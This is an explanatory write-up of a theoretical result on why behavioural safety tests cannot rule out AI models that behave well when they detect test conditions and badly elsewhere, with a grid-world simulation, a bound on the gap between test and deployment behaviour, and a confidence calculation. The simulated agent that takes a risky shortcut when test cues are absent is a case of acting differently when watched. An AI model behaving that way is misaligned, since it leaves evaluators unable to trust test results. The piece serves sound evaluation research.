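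The proof depends almost entirely on the third assumption, which requires a hypothesis space rich enough to contain models that behave well in the tests and badly outside them. If we assume such models exist, the conclusion follows almost immediately, and the proof would work even if no model responded to test cues. Santos-Grueiro accepts that tests might identify a single hypothesis in a much smaller space, such as one containing only linear or memoryless policies. A rich space is a reasonable assumption for a large neural network, but it concerns which models are possible, and a possible model can still be a very unlikely result of training.

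A simulation shows how serious the problem can be when an agent responds to cues that are always present in tests. An agent has to cross a grid without stepping in lava, and in every test the safe route has visible guardrails. One agent always avoids the lava, while another takes a risky shortcut whenever it detects few guardrails. In 100,000 runs under test conditions, the first agent failed 0.009% of the time and the second 0.008%. When guardrails were present only half the time, the first failed 0.024% of the time and the second 48%.

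Santos-Grueiro also derives a limit on how much behaviour can differ between testing and use:

$$V \le \sqrt{2\,I(Z;\mathbf{R})}.$$

$V$ is the largest difference in the probability of any set of actions, and $I(Z;\mathbf{R})$ measures how much the model's observations reveal about whether it is in a test. If this information is 0.02 nats, no probability can differ by more than 20 percentage points. More realistic tests therefore narrow the range of possible behaviour. But the observations include the prompts, so the tests would have to resemble real use in content as well as format. Even a much smaller limit could allow a rare and very harmful action.

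Santos-Grueiro says explicitly that the theorem doesn't show testing is useless. Tests find real failures and measure performance on the interactions they cover. The theorem also doesn't show that a well-behaved model is deceptive, or how likely it is to misbehave elsewhere. It applies only to evidence from behaviour. Measurements of a model's internal activity could distinguish two hypotheses that involve different computations, although Santos-Grueiro doesn't claim that current tools can do this reliably.

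A developer can still make a useful claim from behavioural tests. If a model fails on none of 3,000 randomly chosen test prompts, the developer can be 95% confident that it fails on fewer than 0.1% of prompts of that kind. Suppose that 5% of real use is unlike the tests and the model's behaviour there is unknown. Its overall failure rate is then between 0 and about 5.1%. This range assumes that the model behaves in the other 95% as it did in the tests. If its behaviour might depend on cues that appear only in tests, the developer can't rely on that assumption, and the upper bound rises to 100% unless another assumption replaces it.
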